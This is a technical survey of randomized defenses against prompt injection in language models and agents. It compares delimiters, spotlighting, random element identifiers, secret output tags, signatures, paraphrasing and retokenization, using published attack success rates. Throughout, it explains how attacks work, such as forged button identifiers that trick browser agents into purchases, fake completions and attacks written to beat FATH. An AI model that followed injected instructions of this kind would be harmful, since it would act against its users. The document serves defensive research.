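The most direct way to randomize a prompt is to change the markers around the untrusted text and the sentences that tell the model what the markers mean. Wang and colleagues' defense, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling (PPA), does this, and a 2026 follow-up replaces its list of delimiters with ones that never repeat. Most attacks failed in tests of both defenses, but it is much less clear that they failed because the attacker couldn't predict the delimiter.

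### How Polymorphic Prompt Assembling works

PPA keeps a list of delimiter pairs and a list of templates. For each request, its code does the following:

1. It picks a delimiter pair at random.
2. It puts one delimiter before the untrusted text and the other after it.
3. It picks a template at random.
4. It writes the chosen pair into the template, so that the instructions tell the model which markers to look for.
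5. It joins the instructions to the marked text and sends the result to the model.

The assistant might put the bicycle shop's email between two rows of hash marks today and two rows of tildes tomorrow. The code is public, so the shop's owner can download the whole list of delimiters, but can't know which pair the assistant will draw. Randomizing the delimiters takes about 0.06 milliseconds and doesn't change the model.

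Wang and colleagues put most of their effort into the list of delimiter pairs. They began with 100 pairs, including plain brackets, labeled markers, repeated symbols and combinations of words and emoji. To score them, they took the 20 strongest attacks in their collection, had a GPT model write variants, and measured how often the variants got past each pair, which they call the pair's breach rate. They kept the 20 pairs with a breach rate below 20%.

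They then improved the survivors with a genetic algorithm. In each round, a language model made random changes to the best pairs, the researchers scored the new versions against the attacks, and the best of those were changed again in the next round. The final list had 84 pairs, none with a breach rate above 10%, and the average rate was at most 5%.

PPA scores each pair separately and then picks among those it keeps, without weighting them. Mixing pairs is useful only if different attacks beat different pairs, and PPA doesn't check for this. If the same few attacks are the strongest against all 84 pairs, the developer would do better to always use the pair with the lowest breach rate.

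Delimiter pairs of ten or more characters did better than shorter ones, explicit labels such as "BEGIN" helped, and ordinary keyboard symbols did better than emoji, which never got the breach rate below 10%. A row of emoji is no easier to guess than a row of tildes, so these differences must come from how well the model recognizes the marker as a boundary.

### The breach formula

Suppose the attacker knows all *n* pairs and guesses one. Wang and colleagues assume that a correct guess always succeeds, and that an attack with a wrong guess succeeds with probability *p*, the average breach rate. The chance of a breach is then

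$$P=\frac{1}{n}+\frac{n-1}{n}\,p$$

With *n* = 84 and *p* = 5%, the first term is about 1.2% and the second about 4.9%, for a total of 6.1%. An unlimited list would lower the total only to 5%, while halving *p* with the same 84 pairs would lower it to 3.7%. Wang and colleagues also conclude that lowering *p* matters more than adding delimiters, which they describe as the easy part.

This is the formula for secret delimiters from the discussion of parsers and language models, with the success rate after a correct guess set to 100%. Most of the calculated benefit of randomization comes from that assumption. Every attack on a single known delimiter (*n* = 1) is assumed to succeed, so a list of 84 delimiters appears to make the assistant about 16 times safer. Wang and colleagues didn't measure how often a correct guess succeeds. If the rate were 20%, attacks would succeed 20% of the time against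 a fixed delimiter and 5.2% of the time against the list of 84, which is roughly a fourfold improvement.

For an attacker who doesn't have the list, the paper also gives a version of the formula without the 1/*n* term. This is slightly wrong, because an attacker who always guesses wrong should succeed with probability *p*. The error is negligible for 84 pairs, but for a single pair the formula would imply perfect protection.

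### 1,200 attacks and five templates

The main test used 1,200 attack texts in 12 categories against an assistant that summarizes whatever the user provides. Wang and colleagues ran each text five times on each of four models, for 6,000 attempts per model.

| Model | Overall attack success rate | Most successful category |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | Fake completion, 4.8% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | Fake completion, 5.8% |
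| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | Role playing, 10.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.17% | Role playing, 33.4% |

Newer models have superseded all four models tested. The test was static because the attack texts were fixed in advance, and Wang and colleagues leave adaptive attacks to future work. They report no results for the same assistant with a fixed delimiter or with no defense, so the table doesn't show how many attacks PPA stopped. The test also wasn't fully independent of the tuning, because the attacks that shaped the list were variants of texts from the same collection.

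The overall rates are averages over attacks, but the attacker in the game picks the best one. On Llama, picking the best attack alone raises the success rate from about 8% to at least 33%. Fake completion, the most successful category on the two GPT models, does not need the delimiter. It resembles Willison's second demonstration, in which the text suggests that the model has already finished its task.

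In a separate test on GPT-3.5, Wang and colleagues compared five templates that used the same delimiter list. The best template stated where the user's input began and ended, told the model to ignore instructions inside it, and gave the task in capital letters; 21.24% of attacks against it succeeded. The worst declared a "valid input zone" and a "code red" for outside commands, and 312 of 330 attacks (94.55%) succeeded. The wording around the delimiters therefore changed the attack success rate by more than 70 percentage points, even though the delimiters were equally unpredictable in all five templates.

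Randomizing templates can weaken the defense when some templates work much worse than others. The five attack success rates average 46.6%, so the same attacks would succeed more than twice as often against an assistant that picked among these templates with equal probability as against one that always used the best. Wang and colleagues evidently saw this, because their main test used only the best template. PPA can randomize templates in principle, but its main results come from randomizing delimiters.

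The attack success rate also varied more than tenfold with the test conditions. With the best wording on GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 21.24% of the time in the template test and 1.83% of the time in the main one. The template test probably used harder attacks, and the main test combined the best wording with the best delimiters.

### A new delimiter for every request

*Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling* (Dorzhiev and Liu, 2026) replaces the list of delimiters with ones that the code generates for each request, because a reply could reveal a delimiter from the list and an attacker could then use it in later requests. Peng Liu also co-wrote the original PPA paper.

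For each request, the code generates an opening and a closing delimiter. For each one, it combines the time, a session identifier and a 16-byte random value, and runs them through SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into a fixed-length, random-looking string. It keeps the first 24 characters of each result and places them between equals signs with the label "BEGIN" or "END". Those 24 characters can encode 96 bits, or about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> values, which makes guessing impractical. Someone who can read the server's logs might recover all three inputs and recompute the delimiter, so Dorzhiev and Liu recommend adding a secret key in production, although they didn't test that version.

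Dorzhiev and Liu tested 16 texts, mostly on Llama 3.3 70B. Two of the attacks came from research published after PPA, and they ran each 100 times per condition. One uses disguised spelling and urgency, and the other is meant to override the model's understanding of its task.

| Attack and model | Delimiter from the list | New delimiter each time |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised spelling, Llama 3.3 70B | 88% | 38% |
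| Task override, Llama 3.3 70B | 9% | 0% |
| Disguised spelling, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 38% |

The fall from 88% to 38% is far too large to be chance, but the change on DeepSeek is not statistically significant. Dorzhiev and Liu suggest that new delimiters help more when the model is already more vulnerable, but two models are too few to establish this.

They ran the other texts 30 times each. The success rate fell most, from 87% to 13%, for an attack that splits its instruction into pieces. No attack did better against the new delimiters than against the old list. On 100 harmless requests, a model grading the answers found no loss of quality.

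Each percentage describes repeated runs of a single text. Wang and colleagues reported a success rate of only 1.6% for the same category, split instructions, on the same model with the same kind of defense. They averaged over at least 100 texts and judged success differently, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. But an average over that many texts can hide one that works 87% of the time, and an attacker needs only one such text.

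In one attack, the attacker asks the model to repeat its delimiters, and the model did so in every run, with both the old and new delimiters. This leak does little harm under the new scheme because each delimiter is used only once. It also does less harm under the old scheme than Dorzhiev and Liu suggest. Their attacker already has the public list, and PPA draws a new pair from it for every request, so knowing the last pair doesn't help predict the next. The leak helps only an attacker who doesn't have the list.

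### What caused the improvement?

Dorzhiev and Liu made the delimiters harder to guess and changed their appearance at the same time. Each new delimiter is 36 or 38 characters long, with an explicit label and a string of random digits and letters, whereas the old list contained a variety of designs.

Making the delimiter harder to guess can explain only a small part of the improvement. According to the breach formula, guessing among 84 pairs can add at most 1/84, or about 1.2 percentage points, to the success rate, so preventing correct guesses with an unlimited supply of delimiters can lower the rate by no more than that. But the success rate of the disguised-spelling attack fell by 50 points. Leaks can't explain the fall either, because no delimiter leaked in any of the 400 Llama runs with the two newer attacks. The attack was a fixed text that relied on spelling and urgency, and it succeeded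 88% of the time without using any information about which delimiter surrounded it.

Almost all of the improvement must therefore come from attacks succeeding less often when the attacker guesses wrong. This is probably because Llama treats the new markers as a boundary more reliably, which would fit Wang and colleagues' finding that long, labeled markers work best. If so, a developer could generate one such pair, use it for every request, and get nearly the same result against this attack.

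Neither paper includes a simple control that would settle the matter. The researchers could draw several pairs by the new method, keep each one fixed for 100 runs, and compare the results with 100 runs that use a new pair each time. An attack written in advance should succeed about equally often in both conditions. To measure what secrecy adds, the researchers would then have to tell the attacker the fixed pair and allow its use in the attack.

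A changing delimiter still protects against an attacker who has seen the current marker and copies it, and it adds negligible computation. But it helps only to the extent that attacks succeed more often with a correct guess of the marker than with a wrong one, and neither paper measured that difference.

### Near misses

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring it in *StruQ*. They trained two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, to expect particular headings before the instruction, the data and the response. They then tried attacks that imitate the end of one exchange and the start of another, using either the real headings or altered ones. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded against the undefended models.

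| Delimiters in the attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 96% | 90–96% |
| Wrong number of hash marks | 90–91% | 90% |
| One-letter typing error | 85% | 91% |
| A similar word in place of the real one | 61% | 73% |
| Unrelated delimiters | 29% | 71% |
| Planted instruction with no delimiters | 6% | 5% |

An attacker who gets the delimiter slightly wrong succeeds almost as often as one who gets it right. Even attacks with unrelated delimiters worked far better than attacks with none, although they also included a fake answer, which may explain part of the difference. If we treat unrelated delimiters as a wrong guess, hiding the real ones could reduce the attack's success rate by a factor of about 3.3 on Llama and 1.3 on Mistral.

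A random delimiter is easier to forge than its number of possible values suggests if near misses also work. Dorzhiev and Liu's markers have 96 random bits, but they all share the same frame and label. If a model recognizes markers mainly by their frame, an imitation with the wrong random characters might work nearly as well as an exact copy, and the 96 bits would offer little protection. In their tests, one attack inserted imitation markers and never succeeded against either kind of delimiter. However, it was a fixed text from the original PPA collection, so it presumably didn't imitate the new format.

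Chen and colleagues' models saw the real headings throughout training, which probably made them more likely to accept similar ones. A model hasn't been trained on a random string that first appears in the current prompt, so it may compare the characters more closely. The two models Chen and colleagues tested are also small and several years old.

Choi and colleagues more recently tested GPT-5.2 with attacks that forge data records instead of instructions. In JSON, the attacks succeeded 36–43% of the time with each of five inexact delimiters, including 39% when dollar signs replaced quotation marks. On web page data, they succeeded every time with exact delimiters and 20–53% of the time with inexact ones. An exact match therefore seems to matter a good deal for some formats and hardly at all for others, even within one model.

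The choice of model can matter more than the delimiter. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* compares attacks that forge role markers with a control that contains only a planted instruction. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the plain instruction succeeded nearly every time, so forged markers could add little. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted almost every attempt, with or without markers. A secret delimiter would therefore have made little difference on either model. The delimiter made the clearest difference on GPT-4o mini, which was less resistant than Claude Haiku 4.5 but more resistant than GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the template software altered the angle brackets in the attacker's markers, the success rate on GPT-4o mini fell from 56% to 12% for one marker format and from 94% to 75% for another. The same change reduced one format's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 88% to 52%, but an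 attacker could probably have sent a plain instruction instead.

Ye and colleagues found that style can outweigh role tags, which suggests that an attacker with the right style can get much of the effect of a forged tag without knowing what the tag looks like. Across 1,000 attempts to steal data, they also measured how strongly a model mistook planted text for a message from the user. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was weakest and 70% where it was strongest.

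Chen and colleagues also tested a fixed delimiter. Putting the untrusted text between triple quotation marks lowered the success rate of their strongest handwritten attack on Llama only from 96% to 85%. That attack imitated the headings from the model's training and did not depend on forging the quotation marks, so replacing them with random strings would presumably have left the success rate close to 85%.

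Their own defense doesn't rely on a secret. It marks the parts of a prompt with special tokens that ordinary text can't produce, and a filter removes any attempt to write them. They also train the model on examples with instructions planted in the data, where the correct response is to ignore them. After this training, each near miss succeeded at most 1% of the time on both models. An automated search with full access to the model still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama, down from 97%.

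*LTBD* (2026) takes a similar approach but doesn't change the model's weights. It trains only four delimiters, a pair for the trusted instruction and a pair for the untrusted data, by adjusting the numbers that represent them inside the model. It starts from the premise that "structural separation alone does not ensure" that a model respects a boundary. Both defenses try to make the model obey the delimiter, which would lower the attacker's success rate after a wrong guess, whereas keeping the delimiter secret does not.

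### Spotlighting

Microsoft researchers developed the best-known family of marking defenses. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three ways to help a model recognize untrusted text:

- Delimiting puts a marker before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a marker throughout the text, for example in place of every space.
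- Encoding rewrites the whole text in a scheme such as base64, which represents data with 64 ordinary characters and which capable models can read.

In each case, the prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the marked text.

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. In the delimiter experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, and about 60% of attacks succeeded without a defense. A warning in the prompt barely helped, and delimiters cut the rate by about half. In another summarizing experiment, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the task was to answer questions about a document, 8% of attacks succeeded against datamarking and 1.8% against encoding.

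Datamarking didn't reduce GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding reduced it considerably because the model made mistakes decoding the text, though GPT-4 handled encoded text well. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models. All of the attacks in their tests were variations on one simple, fixed instruction, and spotlighting was far less effective in later tests with adaptive attackers.

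The original experiments used fixed markers. Hines and colleagues propose random ones as an extension, on the assumption that the whole prompt will eventually leak. The application would generate a new marker for each request by picking *k* characters at random from a set of *N*, which gives an attacker a 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> chance of guessing it. With a set of 30 characters, a five-character marker has about 24 million possible values. They also suggest placing the markers at random positions, because text without spaces would otherwise go unmarked, but they didn't test random markers or random positions.

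Guessing the marker correctly might not help an attacker much against datamarking. Someone attacking a delimiter wants to forge the closing mark. With datamarking, the application inserts markers throughout the attacker's text, and the prompt tells the model that marked text is untrusted, so adding more markers would only make the text look less trustworthy. The attacker might still find another use for a leaked marker, but 1 in *N*<sup>*k*</sup> is the chance of guessing the marker, not the chance that an attack succeeds.

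Hines and colleagues say they lack a clear understanding of why spotlighting works. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) offers an explanation for one version, in which Google inserted a marker after every eight characters in the sender, subject and body of emails. Google found that this defense worked mainly by breaking up the tokens in the phrases that trigger an injection. The model could still summarize the email but was less likely to act on the planted instruction. If breaking up tokens is the main mechanism, a fixed marker would work about as well as a random one. Microsoft's version replaces spaces with markers, which splits words less often, so the explanation may not fully apply to it.

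Hines and colleagues also found that the choice of datamarking character made little difference, while Wang and colleagues found large differences between delimiters. These results are compatible because a delimiter appears only twice, so the model has to detect it and retain its meaning, while a datamarking character appears in every line.

### What Microsoft deploys

Hines and colleagues advised against using delimiters in practice because an attacker who learns the prompt can copy them and better methods are just as easy to implement. Sixteen months later, Microsoft (2025) listed delimiting among the defenses it uses internally, with a "randomized text delimiter" on each side of the untrusted text. Randomizing the delimiter addresses the copying problem, but the post's example shows a fixed pair of double angle brackets, and the post gives no attack success rates for the random version.

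Microsoft announced spotlighting for developers on its Azure AI platform at its Build conference in 2025, as described in a company post about the product's security features. According to Microsoft's documentation, the feature converts documents to base64. This encoding is fixed and public, so there is no random delimiter for an attacker to guess. The feature is in preview, is off by default and works only through one of Microsoft's APIs. It also makes documents longer, which raises costs and can push a large document over the model's input limit. The model occasionally mentions the encoding in its answers.

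In announcing the preview, Microsoft presents spotlighting as a way to protect agents and cites the original drop in attack success from over 50% to below 2%. Those figures come from the 2024 experiments on summarization and question answering, which used models that are now long out of date. A Microsoft compatibility table lists the feature as available for models but not for agents, where an injection can do the most damage.

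Microsoft combines spotlighting with other defenses and classes it as probabilistic, meaning that it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't rule it out. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* tells developers to assume that some injections will succeed and to use several layers of protection. The 2025 post compares this approach to address randomization in ordinary software, where the programmer expects flaws and tries to make them harder to exploit.

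To prevent the most serious consequences, Microsoft prefers rules that ordinary code can enforce. After a researcher showed that an injection could send private data to an outside server through an image link, the company blocked that route and similar ones in code. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it, so an injection that gets past every marker in the prompt can still change the draft but can't send it.

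## Unpredictable identifiers and secret tags in agent data

A forged delimiter can work without matching the real one exactly, because a language model may still treat it as a delimiter. But some attacks on agents succeed only if the attacker's text contains the exact value that ordinary code will later look up.

### Attacks that must match a hidden value

Web agents, which click and type on web pages for a user, rely on values of this kind. When an agent opens a page, the agent's code gives each button and link an identifier and sends the model a simplified list of these elements. The code also keeps a private table that maps each identifier to the real element on the page. If the model outputs a command to click element 7, the code looks up 7 in the table and clicks whatever element is listed there.

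In *Agent Data Injection*, Choi and colleagues attacked browser agents with a product review on a test shopping page. Part of the review looked to the model like a button for reading more, but it had the identifier of the "Buy Now" button. When the user asked for a summary of the reviews, the model tried to open the rest of them, and the agent's code clicked "Buy Now" instead. The attack worked on Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. All three numbered page elements in order, so an attacker could work out the right identifier in advance. Claude in Chrome asked the user to approve the click but didn't identify the button. They report that the attack still works on Claude in Chrome with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

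The same attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, because Atlas used random element identifiers. Choi and colleagues' example identifier has eight hexadecimal characters, which allows about 4.3 billion values. The attacker has to write the review before the browser generates the identifier. Even a review with a thousand false buttons, each with a different guess, would have about a one in four million chance of matching a particular real button. As with SQLrand, a wrong guess always fails, here because the code finds nothing to click.

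An attacker who persuades the model doesn't need to know the identifier. If a comment on the page convinces the model that the user wants to buy the product, the model finds the "Buy Now" button in its list and supplies the correct identifier. Random identifiers therefore don't protect Atlas from prompt injection in general. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Zenity hijacked the Atlas agent with a single comment planted in a thread on X. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) demonstrated an attack on Atlas that leaked data from one website to another, which browsers normally prevent.

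For randomization to work, the code also has to rely on the identifier alone. Antigravity also gave the model each element's screen position, and Choi and colleagues could make the agent click where they chose by supplying false coordinates. Randomizing the identifiers would probably not have stopped this.

### Web pages and JSON records

Choi and colleagues then tested randomization on six models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 157 test cases. Of these, 45 were lists of web page elements and 112 were records in JSON, a common format for labeled data. The records included emails, calendar events and comments on the software site GitHub.

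On web pages, the defense replaced the element's number with a six-character nonce. In JSON, each field name ended with the nonce, and the prompt told the model to trust only those fields. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data. The table gives the range of success rates across the six models.

| Condition | Web page data | JSON |
|---|---|---|
| No randomization | 33–100% | 31–43% |
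| Randomization, attacker makes no guess | 0% | 0–3% |
| Randomization, attacker guesses wrong | 0% | 0–1.5% |
| Randomization, attacker guesses right | 60–100% | 0–3% |

On web pages, the defense clearly depended on keeping the identifier secret, because the attack usually worked with the right value and never worked without it. The models probably hadn't become better at recognizing a false button, since only the JSON version included an instruction about which values to trust.

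A correct guess was also more damaging than the original attack on four of the six models. On Claude Opus 4.5, the attack succeeded 33% of the time with ordinary numbering and 73% of the time when the attacker had the random identifier. Perhaps a repeated random string looks less out of place than a repeated number in a numbered list. A leaked random identifier may therefore be worse than a predictable one, so it makes sense to generate new identifiers each time the agent reads a page.

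Secrecy can't explain the JSON results. If it had been protecting the models, an attacker who guessed the nonce should have succeeded about as often as before, but the success rate stayed at 3% or below. The instruction to check the field names may have made the models pay more attention to the record's structure, or the unusual names may have done so on their own. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the nonce and the instruction were always used together. A useful control would keep the instruction but use the same ending in every request. Against these attacks, a fixed ending would probably have worked about as well.

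Randomization had little effect on ordinary use. Accuracy on harmless web page questions didn't change for any model. On JSON, it fell by 7 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changed by less than a point for the other four. Choi and colleagues also tried removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text. This reduced attacks on JSON by about as much as randomization did, but accuracy fell by 10 to 17 points because genuine text contains web links and file paths that need those characters.

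### Complete tasks

Randomization was much less effective when the agent had to complete whole tasks. Choi and colleagues tested this with AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates services such as email, banking and travel booking. They ran a GPT-5.2 agent on 96 ordinary tasks and 108 attacks that forged data. They also ran 935 attacks with planted instructions, but only 0.2% succeeded even without an added defense, so forged data was by far the bigger weakness.

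| Defense | Success rate of forged data | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| CaMeL, strict version | 0% | 36.5% |

The attacks that survived randomization added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment when the user had asked for the total of all payments. The agent didn't have to look up a particular field, so it included the false item even though the item's nonce was wrong. Attacks that had to supply the value of one specific field failed.

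An ordinary program adding up the amounts in the original records would have treated the false payment as part of a text field and left it out of the total. The attack worked because the model both read the list and did the sum.

Progent checks each tool call against a policy that limits what the agent may do. It stopped an attack when the policy restricted the detail the attacker had changed, such as the recipient of a payment. It let through seven fewer attacks than randomization but also completed two fewer tasks, so neither defense was clearly better in this test. Randomization is simpler to run because it doesn't need a separate model to write the policies. An agent could use both, since randomization changes the data the model reads and Progent limits what the agent does afterward, but Choi and colleagues tested them separately.

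CaMeL uses two models. One chooses the tool calls and never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but can't use tools. Separation alone still let 25% of attacks succeed, because forged records could make the second model return false values. CaMeL can also label each value with its source and block actions that would use it unsafely. The normal version with labels still let through 23.1% of attacks, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a bug that dropped some labels. The strict version, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack but completed only 35 of the 96 tasks, compared with 83 for the undefended agent. Most developers would find that hard to accept for a general assistant, though it might be reasonable for an agent that handles only a few sensitive jobs.

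### Secret tags on the model's answers

Developers can also put secret values in the model's output. *FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defense that lets the model answer injected instructions but discards those answers before the user sees them.

For each request, the application's code generates five tags with HMAC, a standard method that combines a message with a secret key to make a string that nobody without the key can predict. Two tags mark the user's instruction and the untrusted text. The other three mark the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and its response to anything else. The prompt explains what each tag is for, and a simple parser then extracts only the answer to the user. With the bicycle shop's email, the model might write both a summary and a limerick, but the user should see only the summary.

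Code generates and checks the tags, but the model decides what to write inside each one. So an attacker who persuades the model to put the limerick in the section for the user doesn't need to know the tag. DataSentinel's secret key has a similar weakness.

Wang, Wu and colleagues tested FATH against adaptive attackers who knew the method but not the current tags. On GPT-3.5, none of the attacks succeeded. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, 26–34% did, compared with 60–98% without a defense. They also removed parts of FATH on GPT-3.5 to see what each contributed:

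| Version of FATH | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Complete | 0% |
| Without the secret tags | 6–18% |
| Without the instructions for sorting answers | 34–56% |

This is fairly direct evidence that secret tags can help, although the sorting instructions mattered more. FATH also made answers worse. When a model graded them out of 10, Llama 3's average score fell from 8.3 to 6.7 with FATH, and GPT-3.5's fell from 7.9 to 6.9.

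An automated search for attacks, with access to Llama's weights, succeeded 70% of the time against the undefended model but never against FATH. Handwritten attacks had beaten FATH on the same model at least 26% of the time, though with different injected tasks, so the search may have missed attacks that work.

More recent tests confirm that attackers can get around the tags. *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization* (Weng, Weng et al., 2026) describes two attacks written specifically for FATH. Both aim to make the model put the injected answer in the trusted section, even if it has noticed the injection. The first succeeded between 5% and 42% of the time, depending on the task and whether the model was GPT-5-Chat or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The second, tested on question answering, succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-5-Chat and 49% on DeepSeek. Neither attack involved guessing a tag, so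 longer tags or more frequent changes wouldn't have helped.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness via Referencing*, use a simpler version of the same idea. Their code divides the prompt into lines and tags the start of each one. The model has to cite the tag of every instruction it answers, and the code deletes any answer that doesn't cite the line with the user's instruction. The original version always used the same tag for that line. An attacker who knew the tag could ask the model to cite it, so they added a version that picks the tag at random for each request.

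They tested both versions on the same three models with 900 documents. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 19–96% of the time, depending on the model and the type of attack. The rate fell to 0.1–1.2% with the fixed tag and 0.1–0.6% with random tags. Nearly all the benefit in this test therefore came from making the model cite its instructions and filtering the result. But the attackers didn't know about the tags, so the test couldn't measure how much a random tag helps against someone who tries to forge it. It also didn't include an attacker who tries to make the model cite the right tag without knowing what it is, as in the attacks on FATH.

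### Moving the check into code

Other researchers use cryptographic signatures instead of hidden strings. An application signs a piece of text with a private key, and the signature is valid only for that exact text. The signature therefore doesn't have to be secret, and defenders don't need to keep changing it the way they would a delimiter that might leak.

In *Prompt Fencing* (Peh, 2025), the application labels each part of a prompt as trusted or untrusted and signs the text together with the label. A gateway checks the signatures and rejects any prompt that contains a forged one, so the model never sees it. This reliably stops an attacker from forging a trusted section, but the prompt can only ask the model to ignore requests inside a correctly labeled untrusted section. In Peh's static tests on models from two companies, attacks succeeded in 260 of 300 cases without the defense and in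 none of 300 with it. Some of those attacks used plain instructions and forged no labels, so the signatures can't have stopped those. As with the JSON field names, the labels and the accompanying instructions must have changed how the models behaved.

Several proposals also verify where text came from. *A2AS* (2025) attaches a hash to each prompt so that an application can reject altered ones before the model processes them. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) links successive pieces of context in a chain, which makes later tampering detectable. These checks can prove that the bicycle shop's email arrived unchanged, but they would not catch the limerick request, because it was already in the email when the shop sent it.

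*Can AI Keep a Secret?* (2025) changes the model's internal calculations to enforce a trust boundary that other defenses only describe in the prompt. It gives every token a signed trust level and prevents less trusted tokens from influencing the model's internal states for more trusted ones. Untrusted text must still be able to influence the output, because an assistant can't summarize an email without using its contents.

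Code can protect much better when it checks the model's output instead of the prompt. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with an automated attacker that learned from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in the application's code, which checked replies before the user received them, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. The test involved secrets embedded in the application, which suit a filter well because the developer knows what must not appear. A filter that recognizes a misleading summary would be much harder to write.

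For agents, the tool call is usually the most important result to check. Weng and colleagues propose a system in which a person signs a list of permitted steps before the agent starts. The list also limits details such as the recipient of a payment. Code releases one step at a time and blocks any tool call that doesn't match the current step. The model never has the signing key, so an attacker can't get it to authorize a different step.

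One test used an automated search to write adaptive attacks against an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The attacks persuaded the model to try calling the attacker's chosen tool in 76% of cases, but the code blocked every call. On AgentDojo, the system reduced successful attacks to zero on three of four models. On the fourth, GPT-4o mini, 8.3% still succeeded, all from an attack that only had to get a hotel's name into the agent's answer, which a check on tool calls can't prevent.

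Checking the signatures takes about a millisecond, but limiting the agent to signed steps lowered its task performance. In 30 simulated office tasks without attacks, the agent fully completed five without the defense and four with it, and its average partial score fell from 33% to 27%. Someone also has to specify the steps in advance. That is practical for a quarterly report that follows the same procedure every time, but Weng and colleagues exclude agents that choose their tools freely as they go.

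## Randomly rewriting the input and switching models

Random delimiters, identifiers and tags leave the text of the bicycle shop's email unchanged. Other defenses change the email before the model reads it, which may break an attack that depends on exact characters. Others keep the text and vary the model or its settings. Researchers developed most of these methods against jailbreaks, and the papers on several of them report no tests on prompt injection.

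### Paraphrasing

Paraphrasing adds a model call that rewords the untrusted text before the main call. If the paraphrasing model samples its words with some randomness, an attacker can't know exactly what the main call will contain.

Rewriting the input should stop attacks that depend on exact strings. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), a widely used jailbreaking method, searches for a suffix of odd-looking characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) reports that paraphrasing cut the success rate of attacks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack.

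A plain instruction, such as the request for a limerick, is harder to remove. The paraphrasing model also reads the untrusted text, so an injection might hijack that model. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises this concern about defenses that rely on a second model.

Liu and colleagues tested paraphrasing against prompt injection on GPT-4. They paired seven user tasks with seven injected tasks, and their attack combined several known tricks, including a fake answer to the user's task. They scored the attack from 0 to 1 by how well the model did the attacker's task. The average score fell from 0.75 without a defense to 0.21 with paraphrasing, but the score for individual user tasks ranged from 0.06 for detecting duplicate sentences to 0.46 for correcting grammar. They attribute the drop to rewording, which breaks up the order of the fake answer, the special characters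 and the injected instruction.

Unpredictability probably contributed little to this result. Liu and colleagues ran GPT-4 at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model pick its most likely words nearly every time, so the same email would usually get much the same paraphrase. The attacks were also static, unlike those in Google DeepMind's later tests of paraphrasing on Gemini.

Paraphrasing did worse against direct injection in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a set of tests for agents. The attacker added an instruction to the user's request, telling the agent to use a harmful tool. Paraphrasing lowered the attack's average success rate across 13 models from 78% to 57%, but on GPT-4o the rate rose from 56% to 63%. A related defense, which rewrites the request to fit the agent's purpose instead of preserving everything in it, lowered the average to 44%. The benchmark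 didn't test either defense on indirect injection.

Paraphrasing also lowers performance when there is no attack, by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1 in Liu and colleagues' tests. Grammar correction fell from 0.48 to 0.01, presumably because the paraphrase had already replaced the sentences the user wanted corrected. Hate speech detection fell from 0.79 to 0.50, while duplicate detection improved slightly. Some rewording might be acceptable in an assistant that summarizes email, but not in one that has to copy an invoice number or check a contract's wording.

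### Random retokenization

Retokenization keeps the words of the input but changes how they are split into tokens. A common kind of tokenizer starts with small pieces of text and merges neighboring pieces according to a learned list, so that a frequent word ends up as one token. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, so "limerick" might be split into "lim", "er" and "ick" one time and into different pieces the next.

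*Baseline Defenses* suggests that many attacks exploit particular combinations of tokens, which breaking up words would disrupt. Models can usually still understand the broken words because their training data contains many misspellings. For the same reason, they can still understand a plain request for a limerick.

In Liu and colleagues' tests on GPT-4, retokenization lowered the average attack score from 0.75 to 0.41, a smaller drop than with paraphrasing. It also reduced performance on honest tasks by less, 0.06 on average, but spam detection fell from 0.92 to 0.71.

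### SmoothLLM

A single random change may miss the part of the text that matters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, therefore make several altered copies and take a vote:

1. The code makes *N* copies of the prompt.
2. In each copy, it changes a small share of the characters at random. It can replace scattered characters, replace a block of neighboring ones or insert extra ones.
3. It sends every copy to the model.
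4. A judge, which may be a simple text check or another model, decides whether each answer is a jailbreak.
5. The code returns a random answer from the majority side. A tie counts as no jailbreak.

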